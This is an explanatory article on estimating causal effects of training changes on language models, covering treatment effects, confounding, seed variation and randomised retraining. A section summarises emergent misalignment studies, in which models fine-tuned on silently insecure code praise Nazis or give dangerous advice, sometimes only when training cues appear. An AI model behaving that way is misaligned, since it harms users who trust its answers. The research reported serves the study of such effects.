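# Estimating How Training Changes Affect AI Model Behaviour: Average Treatment Effects and Where Unconfoundedness Fails

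## Potential outcomes and the average treatment effect

The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean difference that a treatment makes to an outcome across a population. Statisticians developed the idea for crop trials, and economists and epidemiologists now apply it to job training, vaccines and prices. It also applies when AI developers ask whether a particular dataset, fine-tuning step or reward caused a model's behaviour. A developer who adds a dataset and then sees better behaviour has observed only a correlation. To claim that the dataset caused the improvement, the developer must define the effect and make assumptions about which models got the dataset and why.

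### How a language model is made

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training starts with pretraining, in which an algorithm called the optimiser gradually changes the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. Training for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, stopped there, as Horta Ribeiro (2026) notes in the Princeton lecture slides *Potential Outcomes*. Developers now usually train models further. In fine-tuning, they train the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and the optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely.

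The training recipe is everything the developer sets: the data, the network's architecture, the optimiser, the schedule and the random seeds. A run is one execution of a recipe. A seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce models that behave differently. During a run, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and can resume training from any of them.

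### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Suppose a developer has 100 checkpoints, each from a separate run, and plans one more round of fine-tuning for all of them. For some checkpoints, the round will include honesty data, which are examples of an assistant correcting a user's mistaken belief instead of agreeing with it. The rest will get the same number of training steps on ordinary conversations. The outcome is the share of test questions that the finished model answers with a flattering falsehood.

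Each checkpoint then has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the rate of flattering false answers it would show after the round with honesty data, and Y(0) is the rate it would show after the round without. The individual effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). In this invented case, 50 "high-rate" checkpoints would give such answers 40% of the time without the honesty data and 30% with it, an effect of −10 percentage points. The other 50, the "low-rate" checkpoints, would go from 10% to 5%, an effect of −5. The average treatment effect is the mean over all 100:

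ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = (50 × −10 + 50 × −5) / 100 = −7.5 points,

where E stands for the mean over the stated population. Often the developer cares about a narrower group. Write W = 1 for a checkpoint that gets the honesty data and W = 0 for one that does not. The average treatment effect on the treated is

ATT = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | W = 1],

the same mean over only those checkpoints that got the data. The ATT depends on which checkpoints the developer picks, and the ATE does not.

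Nobody can read these averages off the developer's records, because the records hold only one outcome per checkpoint:

Y = W·Y(1) + (1 − W)·Y(0).

Cunningham's *Potential Outcomes and Randomization* calls this the switching equation, because W switches which potential outcome we observe. Statisticians call the absence of the other outcome the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name Cunningham traces to Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference*. Collecting more checkpoints does not help, because each new one is also missing one of its two outcomes.

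Unlike doctors, who cannot copy a patient, developers can copy a checkpoint and train one copy each way. This reduces the problem but doesn't quite remove it. Horta Ribeiro shows why with a parallel case in which the treatment is a prompt telling the model to reason step by step. A researcher can ask the same question with and without that instruction, but each run of the model is random, so what a particular run would have produced under the other prompt stays unknown. The researcher can estimate only the average effect for that question. A second round of fine-tuning also costs money, and the developer in the example trains each checkpoint once.

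The notation comes from *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, 1990), first published in Polish in 1923. In it, Jerzy Neyman imagined an urn for each crop variety, containing one ball for every plot in a field. Each ball is labelled with the "unknown potential yield" of that variety on that plot. When someone draws a plot's ball from one urn, the balls for that plot are removed from all the other urns, just as a plot sown with one variety will never show the yield of another. However much data a trial collects, it gives no direct way to calculate how the yields of two varieties on the same plot correlate, so Neyman advised assuming a perfect correlation, which tends to overstate the uncertainty. Similarly, even a perfect estimate of the ATE would not show how many individual checkpoints the honesty data made worse.

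Donald Rubin did the most to spread the notation beyond designed experiments, especially in Rubin (1974), *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*. Rubin (1972), *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Experimental and Observational Studies*, had already concluded that researchers should randomise whenever possible, but that carefully controlled non-randomised data are a reasonable and necessary resource in many cases. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, gave the conditions under which such data are enough.

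### Why the treated models look worse

The developer in the example sensibly gives most of the honesty data to the checkpoints with the worst problem, so forty of the high-rate checkpoints and ten of the low-rate ones receive it.

| Group | Rate without, Y(0) | Rate with, Y(1) | Effect | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-rate | 40% | 30% | −10 | 40 | 10 |
| Low-rate | 10% | 5% | −5 | 10 | 40 |

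Afterwards, the 50 treated models give flattering false answers 25% of the time on average, since (40 × 30 + 10 × 5) / 50 = 25. The 50 untreated models average (10 × 40 + 40 × 10) / 50 = 16%. Anyone who compares the two averages would conclude that honesty data raises the rate by 9 percentage points, although it lowered the rate in every checkpoint that received it.

A short piece of algebra shows where the 9 points come from. Take the observed difference in means, then subtract and add back the rate that the treated checkpoints would have shown without the data, E[Y(0) | W = 1]. The result, which *Selection Problem*, a section of an online data-analysis text, also sets out, is

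observed difference = ATT + selection bias,

where selection bias is E[Y(0) | W = 1] − E[Y(0) | W = 0], the gap that would have separated the two groups had neither received the treatment. The ATT here is (40 × −10 + 10 × −5) / 50 = −9. Without honesty data the treated checkpoints would have averaged (40 × 40 + 10 × 10) / 50 = 34%, against 16% for the untreated ones, so selection bias is +18. And −9 + 18 = +9.

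The ATT is also larger in size than the ATE, because the developer picked mainly the checkpoints that respond most. *Potential Outcomes and Randomization* gives a longer version of the identity that makes this visible:

observed difference = ATE + selection bias + (1 − π)(ATT − ATU),

where π is the treated share and ATU is the average effect on the untreated. The ATU in the example is (10 × −10 + 40 × −5) / 50 = −6, so the last term is 0.5 × (−9 + 6) = −1.5, and −7.5 + 18 − 1.5 again comes to +9. The three averages answer different practical questions. The ATT of −9 tells the developer what the honesty data achieved where it went. The ATU of −6 bears on whether to extend it to the other 50, and the ATE of −7.5 on whether to put it into every future run.

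Cunningham illustrates the identity with a "Perfect Doctor", who knows both potential outcomes for ten COVID patients and puts exactly those who would benefit on ventilators. Ventilators would add an average of 0.6 years of life across all ten patients, yet the ventilated patients live 0.4 years less on average than the others. A larger sample does not remove the bias. In a simulation with 100,000 patients, the raw difference is 0.24 years, while the true effect is 0.59. The bias arises because the doctor chooses patients according to who would benefit. When a second doctor assigns ventilators to the same patients without regard to benefit, the raw difference is 0.56 years, close to the true effect.

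### Four assumptions

An analyst needs four assumptions to estimate the ATE from the developer's records without the missing column. Two of them, together usually called the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), concern whether the potential outcomes are well defined.

Consistency requires the observed outcome to equal the potential outcome for the treatment the unit received, so if W = w, then Y = Y(w). It fails if "honesty data" covers two quite different datasets, one written by experts and one generated by another model, because Y(1) then no longer stands for a single number. Wager's draft textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives the medical example of a trial in which several hospitals each administer the treatment slightly differently.

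Under the no-interference assumption, a unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment. If Yᵢ(w₁, …, wₙ) is the outcome of checkpoint i under a full list of treatments for all n checkpoints, then Yᵢ(w₁, …, wₙ) = Yᵢ(wᵢ). The assumption fails if the ordinary conversations for an untreated checkpoint include text that a treated model wrote. It can also fail when units compete for the same resources, as Rosenbaum and Rubin mention.

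Unconfoundedness requires that, among units with the same covariates X, who gets the treatment is independent of the potential outcomes:

{Y(0), Y(1)} ⊥ W | X.

Covariates, written X, are facts about a unit recorded before the treatment, here whether a checkpoint belongs to the high-rate or the low-rate group. A confounder is a common cause of treatment and outcome, and unconfoundedness means that adjusting for X accounts for all confounders. Unconfoundedness holds if the developer chose the 40 high-rate checkpoints out of 50 by some rule unrelated to how they would turn out, and it fails if an engineer read transcripts and picked the 40 that looked worst. In *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues (2024) plotted the prices of 9,212 toy cars on Amazon against a measure of their sales and found almost no relation, or possibly a slightly positive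 one. Higher prices still reduce sales, but a well-known brand both charges more and sells more at any given price, which hides the reduction.

Overlap requires that every kind of unit has some chance of treatment and some chance of going without:

0 < P(W = 1 | X = x) < 1 for every x that occurs.

It fails if the developer gives honesty data to all 50 high-rate checkpoints and to none of the others, because the records contain no untreated high-rate checkpoint to compare them with. The treated average would be 30% and the untreated average 10%, and no calculation from these averages could separate the effect of the data from the difference between the groups.

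Rosenbaum and Rubin call treatment assignment "strongly ignorable" when unconfoundedness and overlap both hold. Researchers can check overlap by counting the treated and untreated units at each value of X. They can't test unconfoundedness directly because, as Cunningham's *Unconfoundedness* explains, it is a claim about potential outcomes, half of which are never observed. In the example, the 40 treated high-rate checkpoints ended at 30% and the 10 untreated ones at 40%, so the estimated effect is −10 percentage points. If an engineer had picked the worst cases for treatment, those 40 might have ended at 45% without the honesty data. The true effect on them would then be −15 points, but the records would be the same.

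An analyst can look for signs of confounding. One check that *Unconfoundedness* recommends is a placebo analysis, which runs the same comparison on an outcome from before the treatment. If, within the high-rate group, the treated checkpoints already did worse than the untreated ones on some earlier honesty test, the grouping has missed a difference between them. A clean result is reassuring but doesn't prove unconfoundedness, since the engineer may have seen a problem that the earlier test did not measure. The covariates X should also contain only facts from before the treatment. Suppose the analyst compared only finished models that disagree with users equally often. Honesty data presumably works in part by making models disagree more, so the comparison would remove some of the effect it was meant to measure.

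When a developer assigns the treatment at random, unconfoundedness and overlap hold by design. Without randomisation, researchers have to argue for unconfoundedness from what they know about how the treatment was assigned. Cunningham's chapter emphasises the distinction between the assignment mechanism and the statistical model for this reason, because a regression processes the data but does not make the assignment unconfounded.

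### Recovering the effect

Suppose the four assumptions hold in the example, with X recording the two groups. The simplest remedy is to stratify, which means comparing treated and untreated models within each group and then averaging the differences, weighted by group size. Among high-rate checkpoints, the treated models average 30% and the untreated ones 40%, a difference of −10 percentage points. Among low-rate checkpoints, the averages are 5% and 10%, a difference of −5 points. Each group makes up half of the population, so the estimate is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × (−5) = −7.5 points, which equals the ATE.

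Wager gives a similar example of this kind of reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, using made-up data on cash incentives for teenagers not to smoke. About 5% of teenagers in Palo Alto and 20% in Geneva are eligible for the scheme. In the pooled figures, 35% of the treated teenagers smoke against 31% of the others, so the incentive seems to increase smoking. Yet it lowers smoking by 1.7 points in Palo Alto and 8.9 points in Geneva, an average reduction of 6.5 points when each city is weighted by its number of teenagers. The pooled figures reverse the effect because teenagers in Geneva are more likely to receive the incentive and also more likely to smoke with or without it.

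Stratifying on X becomes impractical when X includes many facts, say the size of the model, the source of its data and its scores on thirty tests, because hardly any two checkpoints share the same X. Rosenbaum and Rubin defined the propensity score, e(x) = P(W = 1 | X = x), as the chance that a unit with covariates x gets the treatment. They proved that if assignment is strongly ignorable given X, it is also strongly ignorable given e(X) alone, because treated and untreated units with the same propensity score have the same mix of covariates. The analyst can therefore group checkpoints by one number instead of thirty-odd. Outside an experiment, the propensity score is unknown, and the analyst has to estimate it from the same records.

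The propensity score also allows a second approach, inverse probability weighting, which counts each unit in inverse proportion to how likely it was to get the treatment that it got:

estimate = (1/n) Σ [ W·Y / e(X) − (1 − W)·Y / (1 − e(X)) ].

In the example, the propensity score is 40/50 = 0.8 for high-rate checkpoints and 10/50 = 0.2 for low-rate ones. The ten untreated high-rate checkpoints each had a 0.2 chance of going untreated, so each counts five times, and together they represent all 50. The weighted average for treated checkpoints is (40 × 30/0.8 + 10 × 5/0.2) / 100 = 17.5, which estimates the average rate if every checkpoint had received the honesty data. The weighted average for untreated checkpoints is (10 × 40/0.2 + 40 × 10/0.8) / 100 = 25, which estimates the average rate if none had. The difference is again −7.5, because, as Wager shows, stratifying is the same calculation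 as weighting by the treated share of each group when X takes only a few values.

When overlap only just holds, a weighted estimate can depend heavily on a single checkpoint. If the developer had treated 49 of the 50 high-rate checkpoints, the one untreated checkpoint would have a weight of 50. If an unlucky seed raised its rate by 4 points, the estimated ATE would move by 2 points, more than a quarter of the true effect.

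A third approach, regression adjustment, models the outcome instead of the assignment. The analyst fits one prediction of Y from X among the treated units and another among the untreated, uses both to predict every unit's outcome with and without the treatment, and averages the differences. With the two groups as X, this again gives −7.5. A popular shortcut is to run a single linear regression of Y on W and X and report the coefficient on W. Wager warns that unconfoundedness does not justify this in general, because the regression gives extra weight to groups in which treated and untreated units are more evenly balanced. If the developer had treated 25 of the low-rate checkpoints instead of 10, the shortcut would return about −6.95, while the ATE would still be −7.5.

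Doubly robust estimation starts from the outcome model's estimate, then applies inverse probability weighting to that model's errors and adds the result as a correction. The estimate converges on the ATE if either the outcome model or the propensity score is right. In the example, a crude outcome model might ignore the two groups and predict 25% for any treated model and 16% for any untreated one. On its own it gives the misleading +9. The weighted errors come to −7.5 on the treated side and +9 on the untreated side, so the corrected estimate is 9 − 7.5 − 9 = −7.5. If instead the outcome model is correct and the propensity score is wrongly set to 0.5 for everyone, the outcome model makes no errors, so the correction is zero and the estimate is again −7.5.

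For Wager, the more useful property is that when both models are slightly off, as they always are with real data, the bias shrinks roughly like the product of their errors rather than either error alone. This lets analysts use flexible machine-learning methods for both models, usually with cross-fitting, which fits the models on one half of the data and applies them to the other so that overfitting does not bias the estimate. However, these guarantees hold for large samples, and a few dozen training runs are not a large sample.

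None of these estimators corrects for a confounder that is missing from X. Researchers have disputed how much this matters in practice since the 1980s, when the economist Robert LaLonde compared people in a pilot job-training programme with members of the general public and was pessimistic about recovering the programme's effect from such data. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba returned to the question with propensity-score methods and, in Wager's account, often matched the experimental benchmarks, without which they could not have known that the adjustment had worked.

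## What counts as a unit, a treatment and an effect for a trained model

"Honesty data reduces flattering answers" could be a claim about one finished model, one developer's way of training, or models in general. The claim also needs a stated alternative, such as no extra training, more ordinary conversations or a different set of corrections. Each reading has its own average treatment effect, and these can differ in size and even in sign.

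### The effect of changing one recipe

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define an effect relative to a training recipe, which they write as ψ. A treatment a is a change to that recipe, y(a) is the outcome after the change, and y(∅) is the outcome under the unmodified recipe. The recipe-specific treatment effect is

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ].

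Because ψ appears in the definition, halving the learning rate (the size of each training step) may affect a model with 1 billion weights differently from one with 90 billion. A researcher who measures the small model has to argue separately that the result also holds for the large one.

The definition is less clear about what the expectation averages over. König and colleagues count the random seeds as part of the recipe, so on a literal reading E averages only over variation that the developer cannot control. Yet the ideal experiment they describe trains many models with and without the treatment, and researchers who do this normally give each run a different seed. To keep the two readings apart, write the recipe as ψ = (r, s), where s is the seed and r is everything else. The effect at one seed is

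τ(s) = E[y(a) | r, s] − E[y(∅) | r, s],

and the effect of the procedure is the mean over seeds, E[τ(S)]. If honesty data changes the rate of flattering answers by −12, +2, −9 and −1 points at four seeds, the mean is −5, although at one of those seeds the data made the model worse.

### Runs, released models and training examples

For a developer deciding how to train the next model, the natural unit is a training run of the developer's own recipe. Researchers who cannot afford many runs instead use models that companies have released, or units within a single run, which changes the question they are answering.

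| Unit | Treatment | Outcome | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run of one recipe | A change to that recipe | The finished model's behaviour | Should this developer make the change? |
| A released model | A choice that some developers made | The released model's behaviour | Does the choice tend to help, across the recipes in use? |
| A training example | Training on that example | How well the model predicts that example | How much does the model memorise? |

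With released models, the average runs over recipes as well as seeds. If Π is the distribution of recipes behind the released models, the effect is the mean of τ(a, y; ψ) over recipes ψ drawn from Π. As König and colleagues note, this equals the effect for a particular recipe if the treatment works equally well under every recipe, but otherwise the two may differ. If honesty data changes the rate by −8 points under one company's recipe, −2 under another's and +1 under a third's, the average is −3, but the third company would be wrong to act on that average because the data raises its own rate.

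Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, use training examples as units. Let Y_c(x; g) be the log-probability that a checkpoint saved at step c gives to the text x if the model trained on x at step g, and let g = ∞ mean that the model never trained on x. The individual effect is

Y_c(x; g) − Y_c(x; ∞),

and a single run shows only one of the two terms. Lesci and colleagues therefore estimate the average over the examples that the model trained on at the same step, which is an average treatment effect on the treated. It is also the ATE if the examples all come from one distribution and the developer shuffled them at random.

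This design needs a separate outcome for every example. Memorisation can be measured for each example, because the model can predict some texts well and others badly. But the rate of flattering answers is a property of the whole finished model, so a training run on 6,000 honesty examples gives only one observation of it.

### Claims about a model and claims about a procedure

Much research on BERT, an early language model from Google, relied on a single published checkpoint. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pointed out that conclusions from such studies apply to that checkpoint, but not necessarily to the procedure that produced it. They ran BERT's pretraining 25 times with different initial weights and data orders. On most tasks, the original model scored within the range of the 25 new ones. But the comparison also showed that the original beat all of them at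 recognising duplicate questions and did worse than they did on a reading-comprehension test. Small differences in the training set-up may explain part of this, and chance may explain the rest.

Testing one model more thoroughly does not fix the problem. Say a developer trains R models and collects m answers from each. If the models' true rates of flattering answers vary with standard deviation σ around an average p, the standard error of the estimated average is roughly

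√(σ²/R + p(1 − p)/(R·m)).

With σ = 5 points, p = 20%, three runs and 800 answers per run, the standard error is 3.0 points. Ten times as many answers would reduce it only to 2.9, while doubling the number of runs would reduce it to 2.1. The formula is for independent answers, but several answers to the same question usually aren't independent, so extra answers reduce the standard error even less than this.

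The conclusions a researcher can draw also depend on which part of training they repeat. Sellam and colleagues distinguish the pretraining seed from the fine-tuning seed. If a researcher fine-tunes OpenAI's GPT-4o three times with different seeds, all three runs start from the same pretrained weights. The results support a claim about fine-tuning GPT-4o, but provide little evidence about what would have happened if OpenAI had pretrained it again.

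Sometimes a claim about one model is the right one to make. An author who suspects that a chatbot has memorised a book cares about the chatbot on sale, not about an average over models that the company might have trained. Lesci and colleagues object to earlier measures of memorisation for this reason, since those measures averaged over many runs and so described an architecture rather than one model. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) make the same distinction in data attribution, the field that predicts how a model's behaviour would change if its training data were different. When training is random, even the best prediction from the data misses the variation between runs. Fixing the initial weights, data order and all other randomness removes that source of error and makes the target the effect on one specific model.

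A developer who confuses the two claims can make serious mistakes. *f-INE* (2025) reports that estimates of an example's influence on a model are inconsistent across runs, so data that looks unimportant in one run may matter in the next.

The mean over seeds can also hide an effect. Suppose every run without some dataset produces a model that gives flattering answers 10% of the time, while with the dataset, half the runs produce models that do so 0% of the time and half produce models that do so 20% of the time. The ATE is zero, but the dataset has made the rate of flattery depend on the seed. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, found a milder version of this in a small regression problem. Removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing a different one shifted the average only modestly but sharply increased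 the spread between runs. They propose comparing the whole distributions of outcomes.

### Can a repeated run supply the missing outcome?

A developer can train the same checkpoint twice with the same seed, once with honesty data and once without. The argument that this reveals both potential outcomes depends on training being repeatable, the seed fixing all the noise, and only the treatment changing.

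By default, the seed does not fix all the noise. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most training, often vary the order. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for choosing investments, repeated runs with the same configuration, seed and device. Their scores on the validation objective ranged from −5.1% to +33.5%, which covers 72% of the range across 100 different seeds. Reinforcement learning may be an especially bad case because a changed action also changes the data for the next update, but the study did not measure how much this contributed.

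Developers can mostly fix this by forcing the GPU to keep a fixed order, but this slows training. Summers and Dinneen (2021), *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found a slowdown of around 15% for the software library they tested. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), training can be made repeatable on a given platform and software release, but there is generally no guarantee of an exact repeat on another type of GPU or a later version. A developer may therefore no longer be able to repeat last year's training run with only one dataset removed.

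If the developer does manage an exact repeat, the argument holds to the extent that the difference between the two runs is the effect at that seed, τ(s), apart from any randomness in the test answers. But τ(s) may be a very poor guide to the data's effect at other seeds.

Summers and Dinneen trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, with every source of randomness fixed. They then trained it again after changing one initial weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. The two models' accuracies differed by 10 percentage points after three passes through the data, but both reached about 90% by the end of training. Across 100 runs, each with this change made to a randomly chosen weight, final accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points, compared with 0.26 when every source of randomness varied. On average, two of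 these models classified 10.6% of the test pictures differently, almost exactly the same share as two models trained with entirely different randomness.

A one-bit change gives a model no information about images, but it still has an effect at any given seed. Two runs with the same seed start from the same weights and use the same random draws, but once their weights differ, the same draw can move them in different directions. A new dataset is a much bigger disturbance than one bit, so its effect at one seed combines what the model learned from the data with a change in training path that almost any alteration would have caused.

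Suppose the rate of flattering answers varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points and, in the worst case, two runs with a shared seed are no more alike than any other two. The difference between their rates then has a standard deviation of 3√2, or about 4.2 points. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a dataset that lowers the rate by 5 points on average will appear to raise it in about one pair in eight. A dataset with no average effect will produce a gap of more than 3 points, in either direction, in about half of pairs.

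The worst case does not always apply. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network at different points in training, slightly changed the weights of one copy and trained both with identical randomness. They measured how far the loss (the training error) rises along a straight line between the two final sets of weights. A large rise means the runs have reached different solutions. At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough to cause a large rise. The same change had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training.

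Summers and Dinneen had found that delaying the randomness reduced variation much less. When they switched it on only after 50 of 500 passes, accuracy varied almost as much between runs as when it was present from the start. The two results are compatible because their randomness continued until the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues made only one change. Adding a dataset is probably closer to continued randomness, since it alters many updates.

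Fine-tuning is generally more stable than training from scratch, which helps outside researchers because most of the experiments they can afford involve fine-tuning. This advantage is less dependable for language models. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, the checkpoint with the most pretraining was the least stable on two of the five tasks, and they saw a similar pattern with OLMo, a larger open model, on mathematics problems.

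The choice of outcome also matters. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, average accuracy hardly moved while one prediction in ten changed, so comparing averages over a large benchmark is more reliable than comparing answers to a handful of questions. Effects at a single seed can be predictable. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets from the fine-tuning data of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and the losses their method predicted had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses. But their method requires the outcome to change smoothly with the weight on each example, and they note that many standard training routines need modification to meet this condition.

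The remaining premise, that only the treatment changes, takes care to satisfy even on a perfectly repeatable machine. Deleting one example from a shuffled list moves every later example up a place and alters the batches that follow. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 50 examples with 2,550 runs of a small language model, keeping initial weights, data order and batches the same within each seed and averaging over 50 seeds. Such controls cannot hold the later data fixed in reinforcement learning, because the model generates that data itself. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) treats the change in later data as part of the effect. The later data is a mediator in causal terms, and a researcher has to decide in advance whether the effect of interest includes it.

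### What the new data replaces

Developers usually plan a run around a fixed budget of tokens, so adding one kind of data means removing another, and the treatment is a swap. Suppose models trained on 60 billion tokens of conversation and 40 billion of code give flattering answers 20% of the time. Replacing 10 billion tokens of conversation with honesty data might lower the rate to 14%, while replacing 10 billion tokens of code with the same data might lower it to 11%. The effect of adding the honesty data is then −6 or −9 percentage points, depending on what it replaces. Because the honesty data is the same in both runs, the 3-point gap is the effect of removing 10 billion tokens of code rather than 10 billion of conversation.

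The developer could instead extend the run to 110 billion tokens. But then the treated model also trains for longer, so a fair comparison needs a control that gets an extra 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. No comparison isolates honesty data from everything else, so the best a developer can do is name the alternative that matches the decision they are making.

Consistency fails when a treatment has several versions under one name, and a comparison then measures a mixture of their effects. If "honesty data" covers K datasets and a run gets dataset k with probability q_k, the measured effect is

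τ = q₁τ₁ + … + q_Kτ_K.

If an expert-written version of the dataset lowers the rate by 12 points and a machine-written version lowers it by 2, an even mix has an effect of −7 points. If four-fifths of next year's data is machine-written, the effect will be −4 points, even though neither version has changed. The developer can define the treatment as one exact dataset, which makes the claim precise but narrow, or as a draw from a mix whose proportions they report. The same applies to details that people often leave out when describing a treatment, such as when in training the data appears.

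### Emergent misalignment and its control datasets

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice, which they called emergent misalignment. In the training data, a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without warning them. One example in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) contains a check for permitted web addresses that an attacker could pass by registering a similar name.

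*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises the original figures. After fine-tuning on 6,000 insecure examples, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 and its coherence score was at least 50. The difference between the two rates comes entirely from the choice of questions, so a study has to define its outcome as exactly as its treatment.

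Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on two control datasets. One contained secure code, and in the other the user asks for insecure code for teaching purposes and the assistant supplies it. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither dataset produced the broad misalignment.

| Insecure code compared with | What the comparison rules out | What stays bundled |
|---|---|---|
| The model before fine-tuning | The model already gave such answers | Any further training, a diet of code, the flaws, the silence about them |
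| Secure code | Fine-tuning on code is enough | The flaws, the silence about them, the apparent intent to harm |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | Flawed code is enough | The user's consent, the harmless purpose, the extra wording |

With both controls near zero, all three comparisons give a difference of roughly 20 points on the eight questions, but they estimate the effects of different treatments. The comparison with the teaching control is the most informative, because the assistant's code is nearly identical and the main difference is what the user asked for. Apparent intent may well cause the misalignment, but the request changes several things at once. The user now knows about the flaw, the assistant is following instructions, the purpose is harmless and the prompt contains extra text. A dataset in which users ask for insecure code without giving a reason would help separate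 the effect of consent from that of purpose, and one with irrelevant additions to the prompts would test whether the extra text matters.

Later work also casts doubt on the teaching control. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching data. The model appeared aligned on the standard questions but showed significant misalignment when the test prompts included cues from training, such as a statement that the task was educational. The stated purpose may therefore affect *when* a model misbehaves more than whether it does.

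Nadaf repeated the comparison on an open model with 14 billion weights and found no sign of the original ordering. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version 4.5% to 8.0%, compared with zero before fine-tuning. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the teaching version did, by about 7% of the push common to both. This suggests that the original difference depends on the training recipe, but it does not overturn the original result, because it is one researcher's work on one model, with a different judge and 400 answers per condition to the same eight questions.

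*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* finds that datasets of bad medical, sporting and financial advice cluster together, away from insecure code. "Training on narrowly harmful data" is therefore a treatment with several versions, and the average effect across them would depend on which ones the researcher included.

Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, in shares from 0% to 100%, and trained at least three models with different seeds at each share. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time at every share up to 90% insecure code. When it was instructed to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 22.3% at 20% insecure code and 25.0% at 90%. Raising the share of insecure code lowers the share of ordinary conversation, so these figures show the effect of replacing one with the other. Models trained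 on insecure code alone do misbehave on the standard questions, so replacing the last 10% of conversation with insecure code makes a large difference there. This is more likely because a little ordinary conversation suppresses the behaviour than because the final tenth of insecure code creates it. A researcher could check this by holding the amount of insecure code fixed and replacing the conversations with a third kind of text.

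## Randomised retraining experiments

A developer who can afford to repeat training doesn't have to argue that the treatment was unconfounded, because a coin can decide which runs get it. Suppose the developer draws 20 seeds and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether that run includes the honesty data. The toss has nothing to do with how a seed would turn out, so

E[Y | W = 1] − E[Y | W = 0] = E[Y(1) | W = 1] − E[Y(0) | W = 0] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

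The first step uses consistency, and the second uses the independence that the coin guarantees. Selection bias is then zero on average over repeated experiments. In any single experiment, the treated runs may still get better seeds by chance, and a confidence interval allows for this error.

Before training starts, nothing distinguishes one seed of a recipe from another, so drawing fresh seeds for each arm works as well as tossing a coin for each seed. The developer can also give every seed both treatments, and then the only thing left to chance is which seeds they drew. A careful developer still randomises the order of the runs and the machines they use, because these could differ between the arms. If all the treated runs come after a software update, for example, the estimated effect will include any effect of the update.

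### Twenty-five seeds and a change to the data

Sellam and colleagues used their 25 BERT models to test a treatment called counterfactual data augmentation, which randomly swaps gendered pronouns in the training text to weaken the link between pronouns and occupations such as doctor or nurse. Each of the 25 models took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's specialised chips.

To measure the outcome, they trained five small systems on top of each BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and tested each system on 720 template sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score is the correlation, across occupations, between a system's leaning towards one gender and official US figures on the occupation's gender balance. A score of zero means that the system's errors do not follow the real gender balance.

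In the paired comparison, each of the 25 models was pretrained for another 50,000 steps on the swapped text, then compared with its earlier self. The scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 before the treatment and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it, so the two groups overlapped. But most models improved, and the average fell from 0.423 to 0.261, an effect of −0.162. The baseline is no further training, so the estimate includes any effect that 50,000 extra steps on ordinary text would have had. A third arm with the extra steps but no swaps would have separated the effect of the swaps from that of the extra training.

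Sellam and colleagues used the unpaired comparison to test whether it helps to use swapped text from the start. They pretrained 25 new models on it. These averaged 0.192, against 0.256 for the models that had received it only at the end, a difference of −0.064. The new runs also hid 20 words per passage for the model to guess, while the original runs hid up to 80, so the swapped text was not the only change.

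Both estimates would have come out differently with other seeds or other occupations. An analyst can't treat the 25 × 60 results as independent, because every model faces the same occupations and every occupation faces the same models. Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap deals with this by resampling along both dimensions:

1. Draw 25 seeds at random from the 25, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
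2. Draw 60 occupations from the 60 in the same way.
3. Compute each drawn model's bias score on the drawn occupations, and average over the drawn models. In a paired comparison, use the same drawn seeds for both arms. In an unpaired one, draw the seeds separately for each arm. The drawn occupations are the same for both arms either way.
4. Subtract one arm's average from the other's and record the difference.
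5. Repeat 1,000 times. The spread of the recorded differences approximates the error in the estimate, and the share of them on the wrong side of zero is a one-sided p-value.

If a study has several fine-tuning runs per pretraining seed, the analyst averages over them in step 3 and does not count them as extra seeds.

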